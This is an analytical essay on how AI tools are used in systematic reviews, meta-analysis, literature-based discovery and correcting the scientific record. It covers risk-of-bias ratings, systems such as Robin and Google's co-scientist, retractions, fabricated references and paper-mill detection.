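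### Judging how far to trust each study

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), Long Ge of Lanzhou University and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet fill in the standard bias questionnaire for 40 trials. The model took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 minutes for a human reviewer, or a little over an hour instead of 21 hours for all 40. This would save two reviewers working independently about 40 hours in total, less than 4% of the 1,100 hours a typical review takes.

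Claude's ratings were much less reliable than the human ones. Half of the trials concerned the effect of being assigned to a treatment. For these, Claude's overall rating matched the three human reviewers' agreed rating 65% of the time, while the reviewers matched the ratings in the published Cochrane reviews 85% of the time. The other half concerned the effect of keeping to the treatment, and Claude matched the reviewers' rating on 70% of them. But a program that always answered "high risk" would have scored 100%, because the reviewers had rated all 20 of these trials as high risk.

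Some of the mistakes were elementary. Claude miscounted how many patients had finished a trial. It also noted that one team had used Excel's random-number function, but still answered that the paper gave no information on randomisation. Agreement on the second group of trials rose from 70% to 90% when Claude answered only the detailed questions and the questionnaire's official rules turned its answers into a rating.

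otto-SR scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreement on the same questionnaire. Its team used a statistic that allows for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, so this cannot be compared directly with Claude's 65%.

An AI can also take the place of the second reviewer. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle et al., 2024) tested this by keeping a rating when a person and an LLM agreed and leaving it undecided when they disagreed. On one checklist for the quality of systematic reviews, a person alone was right 89% of the time and the best single model 74%. When the two agreed, they were right 91% to 95% of the time, and 27% to 30% of ratings were left for a second person. On a harder questionnaire about trial design, more than 70% were left for a second person, which saved little work.

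### Reviews that run from question to answer

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built AutoSynthesis, a system that carries out every step by itself. They asked it whether messages written by LLMs are more persuasive than other messages, mostly ones written by people. It retrieved 28 papers and found usable numbers in eight. A human team had recently answered the same question from seven studies, and AutoSynthesis included five of them. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it could not download the other.

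Of the three studies that only AutoSynthesis included, one was published after the human team's search and another was on a website the team had not searched. The third was irrelevant because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed anyone's mind. A human reader would probably have excluded it after reading the full text.

AutoSynthesis estimated a pooled effect of 0.143 standard deviations in favour of LLMs, compared with 0.020 in the human review. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers had used for reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous for an effect this small, since any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would count as similar. The human team found almost no difference, whereas AutoSynthesis reported a significant advantage for LLMs, with a confidence interval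 of 0.059 to 0.226 that excludes the human estimate. The choice of studies may not explain the whole gap, because even the seven effect sizes in both reviews had a correlation of only 0.69.

Larger tests have produced similar results. *MetaSyn* includes 422 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,585 papers from which AI systems must find the right studies. Systems that retrieved more of the relevant papers did not necessarily choose better among them, and they sometimes wrote inclusion rules quite unlike the experts'. On seven complete cases, *MetaRigor* reached an F1 score of 77%, about ten points above the best competing system.

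### Summaries written in plain prose

Many people research a question by typing it into a tool such as Elicit or SciSpace, which gives an answer with sources, rather than by starting a systematic review. OpenScholar, which Akari Asai's team presented in *Nature* in 2026, is a research system of this kind. It retrieves passages related to the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. A reader can check each statement against the paper cited for it, but nobody has decided in advance which studies count as evidence.

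As a result, the answer can change from one day to the next. The New Republic cites several tests in which a tool, asked the same question at different times, chose different studies and reached different results. Small changes in wording sometimes had the same effect. The magazine also asked Elicit in several different ways whether vaccines cause autism and always got the correct answer, that studies consistently find no link. That question is easy because almost any selection of good studies supports the same conclusion. When ten studies conflict, the answer may depend on which five the tool retrieves.

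Tests of AI-written prose are less encouraging than those of screening. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) had LLMs screen papers and draft reviews on two liver conditions, and found that the LLMs fell short in the writing but not the screening. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme in which experts supervised the AI. The experts rated all but one of the AI's narrative summaries as good or medium, and its data extraction was close to perfect. The narratives averaged fewer than two errors per study, so a summary of ten studies could still contain more than a dozen. The paper concludes that AI is a strong aid to experts but cannot yet work independently.

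Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found in 2025 that LLMs tend to make findings sound more general than they are when summarising scientific papers. Suppose a trial shows that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 men over 60 within eight weeks. If an LLM summarises this as "the drug lowers blood pressure", it leaves out the sex, the age and the time limit, and a doctor might apply the result to a young woman who will take the drug for years. Checking the citation may not reveal the problem, because the paper does report lower blood pressure. Companies have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so current ones may overgeneralise more or less often.

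### How pooling can make an error look certain

Pooling reduces random error, because chance differences between studies tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that the studies share. Suppose a drug has no effect on blood pressure, but the nurses who take the readings know who received it and unconsciously record a fall of 3 mmHg. If each trial has a standard error of 2, a single trial gives a confidence interval of −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero, so a careful reader would draw no conclusion. Pooling ten such trials gives an interval of 1.8 to 4.2, and pooling 100 gives 2.6 to 3.4. The estimate is still wrong by 3 mmHg, but the narrow interval makes it look certain. A random-effects analysis doesn't help, because it accounts for differences between trials, and a bias they all share creates none.

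Boesen and Gluud describe a case in which the conclusion depended on how strictly reviewers chose the trials. Tranexamic acid is a drug that surgeons use to control bleeding. When 128 trials were pooled, they had more than enough patients and provided conclusive evidence of a benefit. The 38 trials with a low risk of bias still showed a benefit but had too few patients to be conclusive. Only two trials had a plan and main outcome registered in advance, and their evidence was far from conclusive. The drug may well work, but much of the apparent certainty came from trials that reviewers had reason to doubt.

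AI makes it much easier to assemble all 128 trials, but its ability to judge which of them to trust is less well established. A tool that speeds up only the assembly would produce more confident answers without making them more accurate.

Fabricated studies make this worse. Someone who invents a trial can choose a small standard error as easily as a large effect, and the formula then gives the fake trial a large weight. Adding an invented trial with a fall of 15 mmHg and a standard error of 1 to the three in the earlier example would raise the pooled fall from 5.0 to 9.4 mmHg. The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* quotes researchers who call AI-generated fake papers an "existential crisis" for evidence synthesis. They propose a network of shared databases that curators update continually, so that when a journal retracts a study, reviewers can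 remove it and pool the rest again.

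## Connecting findings that no one has put together

A meta-analysis combines studies of the same question, but studies of different questions can also fit together when the result of one is the starting point of another. Swanson, whose work on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome appeared in 1986, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) attributes these missed connections to the divisions between disciplines and the volume of papers. A search engine cannot retrieve such a conclusion because no single paper contains it, whereas Bloom's Erdős problems often had a complete answer in one paper.

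### Swanson's procedure

In Swanson's first example, fish oil was A, blood viscosity was the bridge B, and Raynaud's syndrome was C. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have viscous blood, and papers on diet reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Two other bridges, how readily platelets clump and how readily blood vessels narrow, also suggested a benefit from fish oil, so Swanson proposed that it might relieve the syndrome.

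Such a chain can fail even when both links are true. Viscous blood might result from Raynaud's instead of causing it, or fish oil might change viscosity too little for a patient to notice. Only a trial can settle this. In a trial published in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, and fish oil delayed attacks in the cold only for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) says that clinical research later confirmed the hypothesis, which is a generous description of that result.

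In this example Swanson had both ends of the chain and looked for the bridges, which researchers call closed discovery. In open discovery, they start from one end and have to find the bridges and the other end as well. Cestnik, Kastrin and colleagues (2025), in *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines*, reran Swanson's second discovery, a link between migraine and magnesium, in this way:

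1. They collected 1,156 papers on migraine from before 1988, which librarians had indexed under 1,812 subject headings.
2. They kept only headings for proteins, disease processes and similar topics, which left 116.
3. They ranked these and picked three as bridges: narrowing of blood vessels, platelet clumping, and a wave of altered activity that spreads across the brain.
4. They searched for papers on each bridge and found ten substances that all three searches had in common.
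5. They ranked the ten. Calcium and magnesium came top, and four papers had already linked calcium to migraine, so magnesium was the new hypothesis.

The rerun shows how the procedure works but not how well it would do on an unsolved problem. Cestnik and colleagues knew the answer when they chose the filters and the bridges, and a different choice at step 3 could have led them away from magnesium.

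### Fifty million pairs

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* concepts, so 10,000 concepts make 49,995,000 pairs, nearly all of them worthless. A program can list them in seconds, but it is hard to rank them so that someone with time to test ten will find a good one near the top.

Suppose 500 of the 50 million pairs are worth testing. A filter that keeps 90% of the good pairs and rejects 99% of the bad ones would still pass about 500,000 bad pairs along with 450 good ones. A laboratory would have to test more than 1,100 pairs, on average, to find a good one. If the filter rejected 99.99% of the bad pairs, about 5,000 of them would pass, and about one in 12 of all the pairs that passed would be good.

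Even after a researcher has chosen which two topics to connect, there can be far too many possible links between them. Cestnik and colleagues counted the terms that two literatures share and how many of those terms Swanson or later researchers had found useful.

| Pair of literatures | Papers in each | Shared terms | Useful bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's and fish oil | 1,273 and 153 | 27 | 3 |
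| Migraine and magnesium | 1,156 and 7,320 | 228 | 43 |
| Autism and calcineurin, an enzyme | 10,819 and 5,320 | 46,473 | 13 |

A person can read 27 terms in a minute, but in the autism example, which used abstracts as well as titles, only one shared term in about 3,600 was a useful bridge. An open search for the same link depended on an expert's judgement. The expert chose three terms to pursue from a ranked list of 495 rare ones, and one of the three ranked 377th. Someone working down the list would probably have given up long before reaching it.

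### What language models add

Older programs often link two terms whenever both appear in the same paper. This takes little computation, but it ignores what the paper found. A study in which fish oil thinned the blood creates the same link as one in which it had no effect. A survey by Kastrin and colleagues mistakenly reverses both relationships, pairing Raynaud's with low blood viscosity and fish oil with high. A program that only counts words would treat the correct and reversed versions as identical.

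A knowledge graph keeps more of the meaning. It stores each finding as two things and the relation between them, such as "fish oil – treats – Raynaud's disease", and software then predicts missing relations from the existing ones. Alkan and colleagues cite KnIT, a 2014 system that used a network of extracted facts to find new enzymes that act on p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. These systems need accurate extraction and a controlled vocabulary, so they work best where others have already organised the literature. That is one reason most of this research has been in medicine. Most of it has also used only abstracts, which often leave out the conditions under which a result holds.

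An LLM can read the passage behind each link and identify that one study used mice or a very high dose. It can also recognise the same idea under two names. It can write the hypothesis as a full sentence, with a mechanism and a proposed experiment, which gives a scientist more to evaluate than a pair of words. LLMs can also be used in fields that lack a standard vocabulary like medicine's. Kastrin and colleagues cite work showing that most published hypotheses in the social sciences could fit Swanson's pattern.

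These abilities help with ranking, because a model can reject pairs of studies that don't fit together. But an LLM can also write a convincing rationale for a worthless pair, and a scientist may take longer to dismiss that rationale than a bare pair of words. Alkan and colleagues add that it is hard to make sure a model's hypothesis is new and not a paraphrase of published work.

### Tests on papers from the future

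Researchers can test such a system without waiting for experiments by giving it only papers published up to some date and checking which of its predictions appear in later papers. Cestnik and colleagues did something similar when they cut off the fish oil literature at November 1985. The cutoff is fair for a program that counts words, because it uses only the papers it is given. But an LLM's training data includes decades of articles that retell Swanson's discovery, so giving it only the old papers doesn't hide the discovery from it.

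A valid test therefore needs answers that are newer than everything in the model's training data. Even then, an answer can leak into the data through an early preprint or a conference talk. The test is also biased whatever the cut-off date, because it marks a brilliant idea as wrong if nobody pursued it and rewards an obvious next step that several teams were about to take.

The largest recent test of this type is the benchmark in *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026), built from 17,839 papers in eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. For each paper, an LLM picked two earlier "parent" papers whose ideas the later paper combined. The system being tested is given summaries of the parents and has to predict the later paper's main idea. In an example from *GIANTS*, one parent shows that deep neural networks can predict promising moves, and the other shows that a program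 can improve by playing against itself. The right answer is to combine the two, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did.

Another LLM scores each prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real idea. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which means roughly the right topic without the central contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. The team then trained Qwen3-4B on 10,335 examples from language research, rewarding it for predictions closer to the real paper. The result, GIANTS-4B, scored around 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. It also led in fields outside its training examples. On the 5,294 test papers whose parent papers did not appear in those examples, its lead was 34%.

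Two doctoral students in computer science rated 60 predictions and broadly agreed with the LLM's automatic scores (the correlation with their average ratings was 0.76). They preferred GIANTS-4B to the untrained model in 89.7% of comparisons.

He-Yueya and colleagues trained GIANTS-4B on papers from before July 2023, tested it on later ones, and conclude that memory does not explain the gains. But that cutoff applies only to their own extra training. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, and its original training data may include many of the test papers. Comparing GIANTS-4B with Qwen3-4B is still informative because both have the same original training, though the extra training might have made GIANTS-4B better at drawing on papers in that original data. A test restricted to papers newer than Qwen3-4B would show whether memory explains the gains.

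The benchmark also leaves out the hardest step, choosing which papers to combine, and measures only how well a model connects two papers it is given. Someone choosing from 10,000 papers would face about 50 million possible pairs, whereas GIANTS-4B receives the right one. An LLM found that pair by reading the later paper that built on both, so the choice of pair reveals part of the answer.

### Google's AI co-scientist

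Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes a group of agents that run on Gemini 2.0 and produce hypotheses and research proposals. The agents propose ideas, criticise one another's and revise the best, which means much of the computation goes into ranking.

One test used a question whose answer was known but unpublished. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria, to enter a new cell. The team had found that these pieces can pick up tails from many kinds of phage. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis,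 Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes putting the question to the system, whose leading hypothesis matched the team's explanation.

Google's paper compared the two days the AI co-scientist took with ten years of laboratory research. As R&D World notes, those ten years included both forming the hypothesis and validating it by experiment. The AI co-scientist only formed the hypothesis, so the comparison does not show that it would have saved ten years.

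There is also a dispute about how much of the answer the system already had. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a sceptical blog post, repeats a complaint that the team had given the system their own 2023 paper, which contained a version of the hypothesis. That paper reported that the pieces of DNA take tails from phages, but the team believed at the time that the phages had to be infecting the same cell. They later learned that the DNA also picks up loose tails outside the cell. The AI co-scientist therefore had most of the answer already and had to drop one mistaken assumption. It may have reasoned that the assumption was wrong or simply overlooked it, and a single correct answer isn't enough to tell which. Either way, this is a much smaller step than connecting two literatures that no one had connected before.

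Drug repurposing, in which researchers look for new uses for existing medicines, is closer to what Swanson did. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts picked five drugs from the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals. Three killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory, though this success is partly due to the experts' selection.

In the test on liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, Stanford University geneticist Gary Peltz compared three candidates from the AI co-scientist with two he had chosen because they were prominent in the fibrosis literature. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* describes the method, which uses image analysis to track scarring and toxicity in tiny clusters of human liver cells. Two of the AI's three candidates reduced scarring without harming the cells. Neither of Peltz's did, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

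The comparison is too small to show that the AI chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five drugs work, randomly assigning three of the five to the AI would give it both working drugs 30% of the time. ArnoldIT also repeats a claim that researchers had already studied the AI's drugs for liver fibrosis. If so, the system revived an existing lead, which could still help patients but is weaker evidence that an AI can find links nobody has seen.

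### FutureHouse's Robin

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes a system of the same name from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten biological mechanisms, which an LLM ranked by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism involved a layer of cells behind the retina that takes in the waste shed by light-sensing cells. The layer does this less well in patients with the disease, so Robin suggested looking for drugs that help the cells take in more waste.

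Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, listed 30 candidates and ranked them in the same way. Scientists tested the top five on cells, using tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake. Robin analysed the data and suggested measuring which genes the drug affects. The measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a possible new drug target. This gene codes for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

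In a second round the team tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It increased uptake 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis, but 1.75-fold when a person analysed the same experiment. Ghareeb and colleagues explain that such analyses depend on which cells are counted, and that this choice differs between scientists and between runs of the software. Both analyses found an improvement, but the more than fourfold difference between them matters when deciding whether the effect is large enough to pursue.

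The team traced the idea for Y-27632, a ROCK blocker, to one earlier paper, which had shown that the drug helps sluggish retinal cells from human donors swallow more material. Other papers linked poor waste removal to dry macular degeneration. This is Swanson's pattern, with ROCK blockers as A, waste removal as B and dry macular degeneration as C. Earlier researchers had also proposed ROCK blockers for the wet form, for a different reason.

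Some readers therefore found the connection obvious. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied that calling it obvious in retrospect at least meant people believed it, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. FutureHouse maintained that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form, but conceded that this was not a bold leap like AlphaGo's move 37. Both sides may be right, since most of Swanson's connections also look simple once someone has written them down. Ripasudil was a smaller step than Y-27632, because the team already knew that one ROCK blocker worked.

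Ghareeb and colleagues describe other treatments whose underlying findings were published long before anyone connected them. Researchers understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, but they discovered that it protects hearing only ten years later, by screening many drugs at once. The team puts the delay at 13 years for the schizophrenia drug KarXT and 22 for ketamine. These cases suggest that a good AI system could make some treatments available years earlier. However, they are all successes. Nobody has counted the equally plausible connections from the same years that would have failed, and a system working in 2010 would have had to distinguish those from the ones that worked.

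*Nature* published the papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version of the Robin paper adds tests in cells taken directly from human tissue. Nature Asia notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites an AI-assisted project that has gone further, picking the protein TNIK as a drug target and taking it to phase 2 trials, which test whether a treatment works in patients. That project combined text mining with several other sources of data, so it does not show what reading papers alone can achieve.

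### Research as a search among combinations

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modeled each new idea as a combination of two existing ones, which resembles Swanson's problem. If 1% of all pairs produce something useful, 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs and yield about 50 new ideas. The resulting 150 ideas form 6,225 new pairs, which yield about 62 more. The next two rounds add about 112 and 300. The supply of possible ideas grows faster and faster because each new idea can pair with all the others.

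But researchers have to test the pairs, and if they can test only 5,000 in each round, they get at most about 50 useful ideas per round, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends on the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, because possible ideas become abundant.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl add prediction to the search for useful combinations. A model ranks the combinations by how likely they are to work, and a researcher tests them from the top until one succeeds or the next test is no longer worth running. Better predictions move the good combinations up the list, which makes success more likely and the search shorter. The economists warn that these gains may not appear unless testing capacity grows too.

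The following example separates two things that AI might improve. Suppose a laboratory takes three months to list candidates and one month to test each, one after another. If 1% of the candidates work, the first success takes 100 months of testing on average, or 103 months in all.

| What changes | Average time to first success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 103 months |
| AI draws up the list in a day | 100 months |
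| AI draws up the list in a day and 10% of candidates work | 10 months |
| AI draws up the list in a day and the first candidate always works | 1 month |

Writing the list faster saves only 3% of the time, while choosing better candidates saves 90%. Even with perfect predictions, researchers would still have to run one test, which could be a three-year clinical trial. A laboratory that could run ten tests at once would also cut the original 100 months to roughly ten, without better predictions.

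The most important number in this model is the success rate of the AI's candidates compared with that of the candidates scientists would have tested anyway. Robin's developers did not test a comparison list, and Peltz's comparison had only five drugs. A useful experiment would give one laboratory 50 candidates from an AI and 50 from specialists, without revealing which were which, and count the successes in each group. This would be slow and expensive in biology, but easier in parts of machine learning, where a test may take only minutes.

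## What happens after an error or a lost result is found

Scientists have to test an AI's hypothesis before anyone can use it. Similarly, when an AI flags an error, someone has to confirm it and correct the published record. Until then, other researchers go on relying on the faulty paper.

### From a flag to a corrected paper

Suppose an AI checker flags a step in a published proof as false. An expert decides whether the step really fails and whether the theorem depends on it. If both are true, the expert writes to the authors, who may agree, disagree or never answer. The journal's editor can do nothing, print a correction, publish a warning, or retract the paper, which tells readers not to rely on it. If the editor acts, the journal issues a notice and links it to the paper. People who have cited the paper, or are about to, still have to see the notice.

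A lost result is easier to deal with than an error because nobody has to admit a mistake. When GPT-5 found published solutions to problems on Bloom's list, Bloom only had to change the problems' status on his website. Few fields keep a list like that, so although the person who ran the search benefits, the next person may have to repeat it.

### What checking and correcting would cost

Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than $1,250 to run and raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper across 2,500 papers, or 11,650 in all. Assuming, for illustration, that an expert needs 15 minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 2,900 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. At five minutes per flag it would take about 970 hours, and at an hour per flag it would take 11,650.

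A second illustration follows the errors through to a correction. Suppose that AI finds 60% of the errors, experts verify half of those, and journals or authors act on 5% of the verified ones:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.015

With 6.5 errors per paper, the 2,500 papers would contain about 16,250 errors, and only 1.5% of them, or about 240, would be corrected. The 60% comes from the test with planted errors, and the other two rates are guesses. As in the earlier example with 100 errors, acting on more of the verified errors would help far more than improving the checker.

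Some errors take much less than 15 minutes to check. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to review a few dozen published mathematics papers in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. He says that confirming a specific counterexample to a lemma takes him only minutes, while checking all of a paper's proofs might take weeks. Five correct flags are encouraging but few, since a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

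One of the five flags concerned a paper Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote in 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seemed to hold. Castillo-Ramirez's co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections and that specialists learn about many known mistakes only by word of mouth. He would like every paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Such a record would save the next reader from repeating the check, even if the journal never acted.

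### How long a retraction takes to reach readers

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyses 46,087 retractions and finds that the median delay ranges from weeks at some publishers to years at others. Some of the variation may reflect the kinds of fault each publisher deals with, but differences this large suggest that policy matters too.

Retraction doesn't stop people from using a paper. In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) studied 25,480 retracted articles, which they call "zombie papers" because other researchers keep citing them. On Wikipedia, Haohan Shi of Northwestern University and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. Editors had added a fifth of them after the retraction, with no warning to readers. Citations added before the retraction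 took a median of 3.68 years to correct.

The delay varied widely by field. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences. Finding these citations requires no scientific judgement, since a program only has to compare a list of retractions with a list of citations. Shi recommends that Wikipedia editors use RetractionBot, which already does this. Automation could shorten this final delay even if journal editors take just as long to decide on retractions.

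### The proposal for a refutations track

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where correcting a paper is harder than at a journal. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction to it. Only the authors can withdraw it, and they rarely do. But the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, has a formal policy on corrections and retractions.

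One error that Schaeffer and colleagues describe concerns "best-of-*n*" sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A 2020 OpenAI paper gave a formula for the KL divergence, which measures how far this shifts the model's answers from their original distribution. Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only a loose upper limit. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of *n* changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. By then several studies had used the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has reworked those studies' results with the correct value.

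In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He believed the field would not value a paper about it, so he reported it only on Twitter. Overlooked results also cause disputes. Francesco Orabona, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, argued that the main contribution of a paper honoured at ICML in 2023 had already been in print for eight years. Several of the other examples also come from Schaeffer's team, which acknowledges that each story probably has another side.

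Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Referees would review each critique, the criticised authors would take part, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Unlike a post on social media, a published critique would count towards a researcher's career. The proposal's main risk is that refutations can be wrong too. They cite a team that had to revise its attack on a defence method after finding errors in its own experiments. AI could make this problem worse, since a track open to machine-written refutations might attract more of them than referees could check.

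The track would also handle only a small part of what AI checkers find. Schaeffer and colleagues want it to reject submissions that pick at minor details, which would exclude most of the mistakes Bianchi's checker flagged. Those mistakes need something more like the public record Castillo-Ramirez suggests.

NeurIPS published the proposal in 2025 but has not created the track. It lists five main tracks for 2026: the main track, evaluations and datasets, position papers, journal papers and reproducibility. The reproducibility track is new and comes closest to the proposal. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both studies that confirm earlier results and studies that fail to reproduce them, but each study must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and it appears in that journal's proceedings instead of the conference's. Studies must also concern papers published since 2025,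 so a reworking of results based on the 2020 formula seems ineligible. NeurIPS also welcomes negative results and critical analyses in the evaluations and datasets track. Researchers therefore have more places to publish a critique than they had in 2025, but a critique still does not change the original paper.

### References to papers that do not exist

A reference to a nonexistent paper is one of the easiest errors to confirm, because checking it takes a search rather than expert judgement. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. Software looked up each reference's identification number and compared the title on record with the cited title. If the two differed, it searched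 four databases for the cited title. The audit counted a reference as a slip if it turned up under another number and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

The team could check 97.1 million references this way and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026 up to 18 February, when the audit's coverage ended. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had corrected, retracted or otherwise dealt with the remaining 45 or so.

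The 1.6% shows how rarely publishers had found the problem themselves, but not how often they act on a reported error. In most cases nobody had probably told them, since the audit itself uncovered the references, and many of the papers had only just come out. A better test of how publishers respond would be to send them the list and count the corrections a year later.

The count of 4,046 fabricated references has errors in both directions. The software's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of them are not fabricated. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure recall and left out references without a PubMed identifier. The 28.9 million references the team could not check may well contain a higher share of fakes, because an invented paper has no identifier. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern, told Retraction Watch for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers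 in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations of real papers, which are much harder to detect, are a bigger problem.

People who agree that a reference is fake may still disagree about what to do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting every affected paper, because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fake references are central to its conclusions, as they might be in one paper where 18 of 30 references were invented. He points out that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, and would rather correct those papers. Retracting every affected paper would mean about 2,765 retractions from this one audit, equal to 40% of the 6,844 retraction notices that RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts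 worldwide for 2025. Topaz's policy would require fewer retractions, but somebody would have to judge how much each fake reference matters.

Machine learning has the same dispute. Jessica's post on a statistics blog, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, reports an analysis that found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with an invented reference. It also describes a debate over whether to retract the papers or let their authors correct them.

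### Papers that resemble the products of paper mills

Paper mills may invent whole experiments. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognise the mills' style, using the titles and abstracts of 2,202 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products and 2,202 they presumed genuine. Mills seem to reuse templates, so their abstracts share phrases that the model can learn. In a test on other papers, the model recognised 87% of suspected mill papers and flagged 1% of those presumed genuine. In a smaller test, the figures were 87% and 4%.

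The team then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and the model flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. A flag means only that a paper's wording is similar to that of paper-mill papers. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the papers came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be false.

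The test results also allow a rough estimate of the true share *p*. The flagged papers are the mill papers that the model catches plus the genuine ones that it flags by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 4%:

0.0987 = 0.87*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 7%, and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 10%. At those rates, between 187,000 and 273,000 cancer papers would have come from mills. Journals had retracted 2,270 papers in the collection for coming from mills, about 1% of the estimated number of mill papers.

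The estimate depends on the model being as accurate on ordinary papers as it was in the tests. Many of the genuine papers in the tests came from four leading journals or from Nordic countries, and their authors may write differently from most cancer researchers. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary genuine papers, it would flag this many even if none came from paper mills. The low share of papers flagged from the early 2000s is some evidence against a false-alarm rate that high, but scientific writing has changed since then.

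Publishers can retract papers in bulk. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers suspected of coming from paper mills and closed 19 journals over two years. Bulk retractions make the yearly totals vary widely. RetractBASE reports 18.5% fewer notices in 2025 than in 2024, and suggests that several mass retractions in 2024 may explain the fall.

### Whether AI adds errors faster than it removes them

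Fabricated references are almost certainly entering the biomedical literature faster than publishers are correcting them. The rate of fabricated references rose more than 12-fold in about three years, while publishers had dealt with only about 45 of the affected papers. Topaz's team notes that the steep rise began in mid-2024, when the first papers written with LLMs would have been reaching print, though more paper-mill activity or changes in which journals the database covers could also have contributed.

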